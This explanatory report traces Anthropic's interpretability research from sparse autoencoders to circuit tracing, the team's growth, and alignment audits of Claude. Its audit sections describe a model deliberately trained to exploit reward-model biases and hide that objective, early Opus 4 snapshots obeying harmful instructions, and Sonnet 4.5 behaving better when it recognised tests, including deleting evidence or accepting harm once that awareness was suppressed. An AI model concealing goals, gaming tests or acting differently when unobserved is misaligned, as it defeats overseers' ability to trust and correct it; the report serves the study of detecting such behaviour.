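Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three features. Korean text has the direction (1, 0), web requests have (0, 1) and academic citations have (0.6, 0.8). At some token the activations are (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder's weights for citations are 2.5 and 2.5, with a bias of −2.5, it calculates

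2.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.8 − 2.5 = 1

and, with suitable weights for the other two features, gives zero for both. The decoder multiplies (0.6, 0.8) by 1 and gets the activations back exactly. Other descriptions were possible, but with λ at 0.1 they would have cost more:

| Description of (0.6, 0.8) | Squared error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations at 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Korean at 0.6 and web requests at 0.8 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
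| Web requests at 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

Without the penalty, the top two descriptions would tie, and training would not favour treating a citation as one feature over treating it as a mixture of Korean and web requests. The penalty breaks the tie by favouring the description with fewer active features. This assumes that few features are active at once in the model, and if that assumption is wrong, the dictionary will be wrong too.

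The loss does not reward features for making sense to people, and the autoencoder receives no information about how the rest of the model uses the activations. The researchers could therefore use a feature's meaning and its effects on the output as independent tests.

Mathematicians had more powerful methods for finding sparse descriptions, but Bricken and colleagues chose a weaker one, partly because it could handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might extract features that the model itself could not access.

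Outside researchers also helped develop this approach. They took it up after *Toy Models of Superposition* recommended this family of methods, and Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey and colleagues with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still treating them as one option among several. Cunningham and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) shortly before Anthropic's paper, with very similar findings. Hoagy Cunningham was working at Anthropic by the following spring.

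### A dictionary for 512 neurons

The model in *Towards Monosemanticity* was a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, Anthropic's account for general readers, described one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the MLP layer's activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and concentrated on one with 4,096.

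One of the features responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script. The closest match responded to a mixture of foreign languages, so anyone who looked only at neurons would have missed the feature. When the researchers switched the feature off, the model became worse at predicting Arabic. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start and found an almost identical feature in it.

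They had picked this feature because it was easy to check, so they also needed to know whether the others were interpretable. One researcher scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored zero, which meant he could not guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The dictionary already had too many features for people to check them all by hand, so the team also had Claude explain features and neurons and predict what they would do on new text. Claude did much better with features than with neurons.

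The team then tested whether the features reflected structure in the model or only in the text. As a control, it shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an autoencoder on the scrambled version. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The richer features in the original model therefore seem to come from what it had learned.

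When the researchers replaced the layer's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. With their largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%. These figures measure prediction, not variance, and the researchers advised considerable caution in interpreting them because each further gain might require many more features.

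Larger dictionaries also split features into finer ones. In one dictionary, more than a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that there might be no correct number of features. That possibility was a worse problem than the missing 21% for a programme that aimed to list every feature in a model.

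Neel Nanda repeated the experiment on an open-source one-layer model and confirmed the core results, though more than half of his features belonged to a group of very rare ones that he couldn't interpret. He was an outside researcher by then, but he wasn't neutral, because he had been a leading author of Anthropic's 2021 framework.

A dictionary of a one-layer model was of no use to customers, but it changed the kind of problem Anthropic faced. Bricken and colleagues thought that much of the agenda now depended on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", which frontier AI companies knew how to tackle. They estimated that a dictionary for a single layer of 10,000 neurons could need 20 billion parameters, and that training it might cost more than training the model it was meant to explain. Outsiders had reached the same method with far fewer resources. But the team's place inside an AI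 company probably mattered most at this point, because few outsiders could have paid for training on that scale and none had access to Claude's activations.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

Moving from the one-layer model to a commercial one took seven and a half months and a lot of engineering. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, whose parameter count Anthropic has not disclosed. The largest dictionary was about 260 times the size of the largest for the one-layer model. All three covered only the residual stream halfway through the network.

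The open question had been whether the method would work at all beyond small transformers. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2026) presented the result as the answer in the abstract of a version posted two years later. The features were often more abstract than those of the toy model. Many responded to the same idea in several languages, and some responded to pictures of it, although the autoencoders were trained only on text.

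Some features seemed relevant to safety, including ones for bugs in code, deception and bias. In a blog post also titled *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the software developer Simon Willison was delighted by several related to flattery, including ones for sycophantic praise, sarcastic praise and "yeah, me too" empathy. Templeton and colleagues cautioned against reading too much into such discoveries. A model needs some representation of lying to follow the plot of a novel, so a feature for lying is no evidence that the model lies.

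The map was incomplete, because the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, with fewer than 300 features active on a typical token. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million live features. Amodei's later figure of over 30 million seems to include the dead ones. Without them, the share of the model's concepts that Anthropic had found falls from at most about 3% to about 1%.

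Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London when asked, but Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They expected that finding every feature at every layer with their existing methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had taken.

### Golden Gate Claude

Anthropic showed that adjusting a feature in a production model could change the model's behaviour. One feature in Claude was most active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers fixed it at ten times its highest normal value and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude, which would ordinarily have replied that it was an AI and had no physical form, replied that it was the bridge.

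On 23 May 2024, two days after the paper, Anthropic let the public talk to this version for 24 hours. According to its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, if a user asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic had changed one feature among millions, and emphasised that it had not retrained the model or told it to play a part.

This version of Claude was a worse assistant than the ordinary one, and Anthropic did not offer it as a product. The demonstration was good publicity for research that few people could follow. It was also a real causal test, because amplifying a feature that was merely correlated with talk of the bridge should not have made the model talk about it. But ten times the feature's maximum is far outside the model's normal range, so the test is weak evidence of what the feature does in normal use.

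*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes on the paper, welcomed the result but objected to the name of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The label fits only the strongest activations, and most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The Arabic feature in the toy model was similar, since only a quarter of the tokens that barely activated it were in Arabic script. This hardly matters for a bridge, but if a feature named "deception" were used to raise alarms, most of them could be false unless somebody set the threshold carefully.

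### From Dallas to Austin

A dictionary of parts from the middle of a model cannot explain how the model gets from a question to an answer. To explain that, the team needed to trace circuits, which it had never been able to do through MLP layers. It published a method in March 2025, ten months after the Sonnet paper. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the technique. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small, fast model.

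Anthropic's researchers began with a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few features at a time, so it can replace the layer. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers, which keeps the chains of features short. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers.

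When the transcoder takes the place of every MLP layer, the result is a replacement model, built from features that people can try to read. It is an imperfect copy. In tests on a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. So the researchers corrected the copy separately for each prompt they studied. They added back the errors, that is, whatever the transcoder had failed to predict, and they fixed the attention patterns at the values they had in the original. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Within it, one feature's direct influence on another is a simple product:

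contribution of A to B = activation of A × weight from A to B

An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the likely outputs, and its arrows show how much each node adds to the nodes it points to. A full graph is too large to read, so software removes the nodes that matter least, and researchers group similar features by hand.

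In their simplest example, Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, the token "Dallas" activated a group of features related to Texas, while "capital" activated a group that makes the names of capitals more likely. Both groups then fed into a third group that promotes the word "Austin". To illustrate with invented numbers, a Texas group with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to the Austin group contributes 1, and a capital group with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2. The larger a contribution is, the more removing it should lower the likelihood of "Austin".

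The graph also had a weaker arrow straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku was partly relying on a memorised association. Because the graph describes a copy of Haiku and might not be true of Haiku itself, the researchers had to test the route through Texas in the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and put in California features taken from another prompt, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

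Other graphs were more surprising. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the second line's last word were active before that line had begun. When it added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, Haiku described carrying the one. This mismatch was harmless, but it supports the claim that developers cannot rely on a model's account of its own reasoning.

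These examples are successes the researchers selected. They reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graph captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand how the model processed a prompt of a few dozen words. Nobody could have checked a model's everyday traffic this way. Anthropic had only begun to try its interpretability tools in audits, where it may be worth spending a few hours on one suspicious answer.

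The researchers had also fixed the attention patterns, so their graphs could not show why a head attended to one token rather than another. In 2021 the team could explain this in toy models but understood almost nothing about the MLP layers. By 2025 it could trace some of the computation in a commercial model's MLP layers, but it had no comparable method for attention.

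## How did the team grow, and what protected its time?

The team that produced these results was small, with 18 members in June 2024, three weeks after it published its map of Claude 3 Sonnet. It has grown since, though probably more slowly than the rest of Anthropic. The company has never fully explained in public how it decided each year to keep paying for the work. The most likely reasons are that a founder led the team, that the work was cheap at first, and that it produced enough results to justify spending more.

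### How many people?

The figure of 18 comes from Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), an article meant to attract engineers. The team wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers. Its members worked in San Francisco, Boston, New York, Seattle and London, and some had trained in neuroscience, biology or physics.

This seems to be the only dated count of the team that Anthropic has published. For other years, the nearest substitute is the number of authors on a major paper. *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025, had 27, according to the full citation in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. If Anthropic had filled the seven posts it mentioned in June 2024 and nobody had left, the team would have had 25 members, so 27 is a plausible rough size. But an author list can include people from other teams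 who helped, and it omits members who spent the year on something else.

The list is better evidence of turnover. It leaves out Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and Hume, who were named first on the main papers from 2021 and 2022. Nanda had left Anthropic, but the others may have been working on other things. The list does include Olah, as well as Bricken, Templeton and Conerly, who were among the first-named authors in 2023 and 2024.

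An estimate of about 50 people for late 2025 also circulates, but it has no published source. Anthropic's job advertisements neither support nor contradict it. In one online in January 2026, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, the company called the team "fast-growing" and was still looking for researchers and engineers, but did not give the team's size.

The figures for the company as a whole are better. The two most recent appear in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), which took them from the registration statement for the share offering.

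| Date | Interpretability team | All of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | unknown | 17 |
| June 2024 | 18 | unknown |
| End of 2024 | unknown | about 940 |
| March 2025 | 27 authors on one paper | unknown |
| September 2026 | unknown | 5,300 |

Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. The interpretability team had 18 members in 2024 and would have needed at least 100 by September 2026 to keep pace. *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, puts the number of people doing this kind of research full time at 100 to 200 across all organisations. Anthropic probably employs fewer than half of them, so the team's share of the company has probably fallen from about 2% in 2024. That doesn't necessarily mean the company cared less about interpretability, since a business growing this fast has to hire many people to sell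 and run its products.

The team's salaries were small compared with Anthropic's spending on computing. In mid-2025, Anthropic advertised a *Research Engineer, Interpretability* job at $315,000 to $560,000 a year. *Circuit Tracing* has 27 authors, and if all of them earned salaries in that range, they cost between $8.5 million and $15 million a year, before shares, benefits and computing. That would have been about 0.1% to 0.2% of the $7.3 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. How much of that computing went to interpretability is unknown, and it may well have cost more than the people.

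### When the data outgrew one chip

The early papers had required relatively little engineering. Sparse autoencoders changed that, and in 2024 Anthropic described two of the problems they caused.

One engineering problem was shuffling the training data. An autoencoder that receives activations in their original order may learn patterns that come only from that order, so researchers have to shuffle them first. This was trivial while all the data fitted on a single GPU, the type of chip used to train neural networks. When the data outgrew memory, the team split the work into several jobs, each of which read the whole dataset and wrote out its own share of the shuffled result. The team knew this would scale badly, but it was quick to set up. Shuffling took hours at first, then days. By the time the team was working on *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had 100 terabytes of training data, and shuffling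 had become "a major headache".

The team then adapted a method from a blog post by the trading firm Jane Street. Each job reads only its own part of the data, shuffles it, and splits it into, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs make up the first hundredth of the final order, though that hundredth still needs shuffling. One pass replaces a single large shuffle with 100 shuffles, each a hundredth of the size. Starting from 100 terabytes, the first pass leaves sets of 1 terabyte, too big for a machine with 100 gigabytes of memory. The second leaves sets of 10 gigabytes, which the machine can shuffle directly.

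The other problem was showing people what a feature responds to. The team wanted examples for each of several million features, drawn from a dataset of 100 million tokens. A single job once did this, but the team later split the text and the features among many jobs. For each feature, a job kept the tokens that activated it most, plus ten times as many random tokens that activated it at all. Another stage merged the results. The random examples guard against names that fit only a feature's strongest activations, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

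None of this was new computer science, as Anthropic acknowledged about the shuffling. But it expected engineering to become one of the main bottlenecks in interpretability, so it was advertising for engineers.

Because many research ideas fail, the team also had a policy of not building much infrastructure for an idea until it showed some success. Nobody knew at first whether sparse autoencoders would work, and the team built larger systems only as experiments made it more confident. Strad, a blogger who summarised a recorded discussion among team members, reports that much of their work was deciding which code to write fast and throw away, and which to build properly. This approach limited the time lost to failed ideas, and by the time the team needed a lot of computing power, it had results from smaller experiments to support the method.

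### Engineers, researchers and fellows

The team did not separate its engineers from its researchers. According to Anthropic, people often switched between the two kinds of work, improving the system enough to launch an experiment and then going back to research, so the team preferred generalists. In the 2025 job advertisement, Anthropic asked for five to ten years of experience building software, but only "some experience" of contributing to AI research.

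Engineers also made it easier for the team to study the company's own models. Garcon, a tool the team described on its website in 2021, lets a researcher inspect and experiment on a large model's internals from an interactive coding notebook. Anthropic still cited it as a representative engineering project in 2025. By then the team had used its inside access to study two commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

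The team also worked with the pretraining group, which handles the first stage of training on text, on a project called Interpretability Architectures. Anthropic did not describe the project in the advertisement, but the name suggests an attempt to design models that are easier to understand, which the team had tried in 2022 with little success.

By 2026 some of the research came through the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which outside participants work with the company's researchers. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included one such project, by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson. A sparse autoencoder produces a separate list of features for every token, so even a short conversation can leave a researcher with thousands of activations to read, many of them about syntax. The three averaged the activations over each turn of the conversation and trained an autoencoder on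 the averages, which gives one list per turn. A Claude model acting as judge chose the new features as the better complete description of a turn 77% of the time. The new features were worse for identifying a particular turn from a set of ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary features.

In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* on a second fellows' project, led by Kola Ayonrinde, which improved a tool for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers. Der and his colleagues had tested their method on Qwen, a family of openly available models, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey put a demonstration on a Qwen model online. If fellows typically work on open models, the programme gives the team extra help without giving newcomers access to Claude, but two projects are too few to establish that pattern.

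### A site of its own

The team created its own website partly because Distill was on hiatus and partly because, as Anthropic explained, interpretability benefits greatly from interactive articles that let readers explore the data. The team followed the example of the researcher David Ha, who simply created websites for his projects.

The site also allowed the team to publish very small results. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) was the first in a series of informal reports. There were five by March 2024, and by 2025 the team described them as monthly. The team asked readers to treat the contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and said it would probably never write papers about some of them.

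A typical item in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (August 2025) describes an experiment by Isaac Kauvar. He told Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that this was a big math problem for grown-ups and suggested playing with blocks. Without the instruction, it answered correctly. Kauvar used an attribution graph to trace part of the reason. The instruction activated features for speaking as a child, which strengthened the model's tendency to say "I don't know". When he amplified one of those features and asked the model its age, it said it was five. The work took one prompt and one graph, and would have been too slight for a journal.

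The reasons for creating the site are documented, but its effect on the team's time is an inference. The team could publish at any length whenever it was ready, and did not have to turn each finding into a conference paper. Strad reports that the researchers did not organise their work around publishing papers. The first informal update came out during the slow year before *Towards Monosemanticity*, so the format may have made that year look less empty.

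The arrangement had drawbacks. Colleagues edited the informal updates, and colleagues are less likely than strangers to question a team's basic assumptions. The interactive pages also took a lot of work, including building a system to collect examples of each feature.

### Who led the team?

Olah was the team's research lead from at least November 2024 to January 2026. Anthropic gave him that title in recruitment notices for a team manager at the start and end of that period. Judging by his earlier role at OpenAI, he had probably led the team since it began.

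Anthropic planned to pair each manager with a research lead who worked as an "individual contributor", someone with no staff to supervise. The two would decide on direction and hiring together, while the manager looked after careers, performance and the execution of projects. This is a fairly elaborate structure for a small group, and it allowed a senior scientist to keep doing research.

It is less clear who has led the team since. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, refers to "Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic", which could mean the whole team or a group within it. Lindsey also wrote the December 2026 announcement of new priorities on the team's behalf. He had evidently become one of its most senior members, but Anthropic does not appear to have announced that he replaced Olah.

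Olah's role had widened. The Catholic Herald's *The machine in the garden* mentions a *New York Times* report that he met religious leaders to discuss how to make Claude morally good and whether AI models might be conscious.

### Why the work continued

Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on a long-term agenda, but that its priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. Long-term research was therefore its top priority from 2021 until about the end of 2025.

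The most obvious explanation is that Olah was a co-founder. In most companies, the head of a small research group with no product has to persuade an executive to keep funding it every year, but Olah was a fellow founder of the executives. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), he is one of seven founders who will together keep their voting majority after the share offering. His leadership of the research is documented, but nobody has published an account of him defending its budget, so the protection is inferred. Nobody can separate his influence from that of Amodei, who as chief executive probably had more say over the money.

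The early work was also cheap, which probably helped. Toy models and two-layer transformers need little computing power, so the team had no reason to compete for large numbers of chips with the people training Claude. Sources document the modest engineering, but the lack of competition is an inference. Low costs can explain only the first two years or so. By 2025 the team's engineers were collecting petabytes of activations (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), and the company had to want the results enough to pay for them.

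The team says that success with sparse autoencoders led it to invest more in infrastructure, and Amodei credited recent breakthroughs for his confidence in 2025. Both statements came after the successes, when it was easy to present the spending as a response to evidence. The slow year from late 2022 to late 2023 is a better test of whether funding depended on results, because Anthropic kept funding the team without a major new one. Good results may explain why the team grew, but its survival that year depended on people who already believed in the work.

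The team used its research to recruit for itself. Its job advertisements directed applicants to its papers, a Stanford lecture and a *New York Times* podcast, and the 2024 article on engineering was openly a recruitment pitch. The work also brought publicity, and TIME named Chris Olah one of the 100 most influential people in AI (*Chris Olah*, 2024). But there is no public evidence that the team's reputation drew many people to other parts of Anthropic, or that this affected the team's budget.

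The team's stated purpose also protected its time, because it included no quarterly target. On O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World*, team member Emmanuel Ameisen described the team's mandate as "to basically understand how the models work".

The team was never completely free of the company's plans, though. In 2024 it already framed its research roadmap in terms of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which at the time committed the company to meeting safety milestones before it developed or deployed models above certain levels of capability. Within those limits, the team described its day-to-day research as "very exploratory". It also worked closely with other research groups, especially the one responsible for alignment, and praised the "porous" borders between them. Such borders make it easy to get help, but other groups can just as easily ask for it. By mid-2025, Anthropic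 expected its interpretability engineers, as part of their job, to build tools that other teams could use to make models safer.

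## How did interpretability tools first enter audits of Claude?

Anthropic first published a substantial interpretability assessment of an unreleased model in September 2025, in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six months earlier, its researchers had practised on a model in which they had planted a flaw. Both were alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has hidden goals or harmful tendencies.

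### A rehearsal with a planted flaw

An audit of an ordinary model is hard to grade, because nobody knows what the auditors ought to have found. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues therefore trained a model to have a hidden objective that the auditors did not know. Amodei cited this planted-flaw exercise a month later.

The secret involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Reward models have biases that a language model can learn to exploit. The researchers made up dozens of biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on invented documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model went on to exploit others that were described only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general objective of doing whatever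 reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it not to admit this.

Four teams who knew none of this then looked for worrying behaviour in the model and tried to explain it. Three had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, as a customer could, did not find it.

The successful teams searched the training data, questioned the model in unusual ways and used sparse autoencoders. An auditor who searches the training data has to guess what to look for, and a strange recipe does not obviously suggest searching for reward models. With an autoencoder, the auditor can list the features that are active while the model writes the recipe, then see which other texts activate them. If one of those features is also active on documents about biased reward models, the auditor has found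 the link without having to guess it. Questioning works only if the model reveals its hidden objective. The researchers had trained it not to, although auditors could sometimes get around that training by having the model write the user's side of a conversation.

The exercise can't show how much the autoencoders helped, though. The fourth team lacked access to both the model's internals and its training data, and either lack could explain its failure. Amodei credited interpretability tools with helping only some of the successful teams. A follow-up study compared eight techniques, but its researchers already knew what the flaw was. The flaw may also have been unusually easy to recognise inside the model, because documents in the training data described it explicitly. If a goal arose by itself, auditors would have no such documents to search, and might find no feature with such an obvious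 meaning.

### Claude Opus 4: a pilot with few tools

The first release after this rehearsal was Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, in May. Their *System Card* (2025), the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and risks, contained Anthropic's first broad alignment assessment. Anthropic wrote that the assessment built on the hidden-objectives research. It mainly borrowed that research's methods of questioning the model. For example, staff started the model's reasoning with words that encouraged honest reflection, or had it write in a voice other than the assistant's.

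The assessment mentions interpretability only as "lightweight interpretability pilots", one of the listed methods that had found no sign of hidden goals. Anthropic did not describe the pilots. It acknowledged that the assessment left out most of the mechanistic interpretability tools it expected to matter in later audits.

The interpretability pilots added only a line to the report on Opus 4. The important findings came from behavioural tests, which examined what the model wrote, and led Anthropic to change how it trained the model. Early snapshots (copies of the model saved during training) obeyed harmful instructions from developers. One, told to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out a training dataset. It restored the data and made other changes before release.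 Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, had advised against deploying an early snapshot at all.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubted that Opus 4 was secretly dangerous, but wondered whether the evidence would have been any different if the model were deceptive. Anthropic had been funding interpretability to solve this problem, but it hardly used the tools in May 2025.

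### Claude Sonnet 4.5: did the model behave well because it recognised the tests?

The card for Claude Opus 4.1, an update released in August, has no section on interpretability. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included what the company believed to be "the first pre-deployment white-box interpretability assessment". White-box methods inspect a model's internals, whereas black-box methods use only its inputs, outputs and written reasoning. The pilots in May make it slightly less clear that this assessment was the first, but Sonnet 4.5 was the first model for which Anthropic published the methods and results of such work. The white-box work takes up 26 pages, according to *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, an outside commentary.

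In Anthropic's main behavioural audit, one Claude model invents situations and plays the people in them, while another scores how the model under test behaves. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Sonnet 4, the best earlier model, by more than 50%. But in about 13% of the transcripts, it refused to go along with the scenario or pointed out that something was suspicious. In one, a simulated user kept reversing his political opinions, and Sonnet 4.5 replied, "I think you're testing me." A different check had found such remarks from Opus 4 in only 5 of 414 transcripts.

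Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, spoken or unspoken, that it is being tested. Anthropic had noticed that models rarely do anything harmful after saying that they are in a test, so Sonnet 4.5's good score might partly reflect its ability to spot tests. Discarding every transcript in which the model mentioned a test would not help if it sometimes recognised a test without saying so. The researchers therefore asked whether unspoken awareness was affecting the model's behaviour, and how the model would behave if they could remove that awareness.

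**Finding the features.** The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. They checked that it rebuilt the activations of other snapshots about equally well. Then they gave the same tests to an early snapshot and to the final model, averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens, and ranked the features by how much they had risen:

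change = average activation in the final model − average activation in the early snapshot

Several of the features that rose most concerned artificial content, including four that the researchers labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The feature for fake or suspicious content rose more than any other on two sets of tests. One was a set of honeypots, where the researchers measured activations on the prompts alone, so the rise there can't be a by-product of the model's own remarks about being tested. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents from the training data.

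The features that rose most also included some for JavaScript code and for colons in data files, so the researchers had to use judgement to pick out the four. Among the features that fell most, one responded to harmful, mystical-sounding AI characters and another to jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Their fall suggests that the later training had also made real improvements.

The researchers made a separate check that needed no features. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. They exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4:

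amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit)

The technique, which came from Goodfire, amplifies the difference between a new model's word scores and an old one's. If a word scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one, it scores 3 when α, the strength of the amplification, is 1. The amplified model wrote more often, and often earlier, that it was in a test.

**Suppressing them.** A feature can rise without affecting what the model does. To test for an effect, the researchers subtracted directions from the activations while the model worked:

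h′ = h − s × d

Here h is the model's activations at one token, d is a direction connected with evaluation awareness, and s is the strength of the intervention. The researchers tried 14 directions, ten of which were autoencoder features, including the four risers. The other four were built from pairs of sentences, much as a probe is. For example, the researchers recorded the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those for the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". The intervention does nothing if s is too low and makes the model write nonsense if s is too high, so they adjusted it by hand to get the largest effect without much damage.

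The results varied a good deal between tests:

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Harmful actions normally | Harmful actions after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

In one honeypot, the model plays an assistant that has been leaking a company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is due, and a maintenance window lets the model delete the evidence without leaving a log. Normally, Sonnet 4.5 refused emphatically and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from "testing" and towards "conversation", it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the model deleted the files without writing any reasoning, which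 is unusual when a model misbehaves without steering, and Anthropic acknowledged that the steering might simply have damaged its ability to think.

Any strong interference might make a model behave worse, so the researchers also suppressed ten autoencoder features chosen at random, at the same strength as the features they suspected. Random suppression reduced the remarks about testing by less and produced no harmful actions. This is a good control for the features, but it suits the directions taken from sentence pairs less well, because the researchers did not scale those to the same length. Some of the pairs could have had a larger effect partly because the intervention was stronger.

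Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in about 11% of the honeypots. At face value, the strongest suppression of Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested undid about three quarters of its improvement on that test, but suppression along most directions undid less than half of it or none. The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios from Sonnet 4.5's training, so the model may have found them especially easy to recognise. On research sabotage, where Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%, suppression undid only a small part of the improvement. The gains therefore seem to be partly real and partly due to the model recognising the tests, in proportions that vary by test.

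The researchers also repeated the suppression during 50 longer audits. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 ran a mine whose waste was poisoning villages downstream. Normally it called this a test and refused to take part. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it kept production going and described the harm as "a manageable trade-off". Suppressing that feature increased several kinds of bad behaviour more than random suppression did, but never above the levels of Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1.

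To study the features in normal use, the researchers took 1,000 responses from the early snapshot and set aside those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the four features were only slightly better than chance at predicting which responses were harmful. They explain at most a small part of why the model sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly.

Anthropic found no sign that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its testers. With the features suppressed, the model mostly went along with harmful requests and did not pursue goals of its own. The company suspected that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* likewise concluded that the results do not suggest secret misalignment. No features for deception or secrecy stood out among those that changed during training, but Anthropic called these experiments "far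 from airtight". An autoencoder that misses many of a model's concepts could easily miss deception or secrecy. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* contains the objection that a scheming model would do best to misbehave only very rarely, and a hundred prompts are unlikely to catch rare behaviour.

### What Anthropic changed for Claude Opus 4.5

For its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the parts of training that it suspected of teaching Claude to spot tests. According to the model's *System Card* (2025), published in November, Anthropic never trained it on anything resembling a honeypot. Anthropic only removed material, and did not penalise the model for showing awareness of being tested. This is consistent with Amodei's warning about training on the results of a scan, since a penalty might only have taught Claude to stop mentioning tests.

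The fix worked only partly. An early snapshot of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 had, but by the end of training the rate had risen to about Sonnet 4.5's level. Anthropic suspected that the rate rose because other training encouraged the model to think about why a user might be asking something.

When the researchers repeated the suppression experiments, harmful behaviour rose only slightly, and only in a few settings. They subtracted vectors 0.25 times as long as the average activation. The comparison with random features was less clear than before. In the main behavioural audits, suppressing random features had similar, though weaker, effects. In tests of sycophancy and of deceiving users, it sometimes had about as much effect as suppressing the suspected ones, and suppressing some of the suspected directions even improved the model's behaviour. In the blackmail test,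 however, harmful actions rose slightly when the researchers suppressed some of the suspected directions, but not when they suppressed random ones.

Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested affected the behaviour of Opus 4.5 noticeably less than that of Sonnet 4.5. However, the directions used to represent that awareness and some of the tests had changed between the two studies. The smaller effect could mean that Opus 4.5 relied less on recognising tests, or that the new directions captured its awareness less well.

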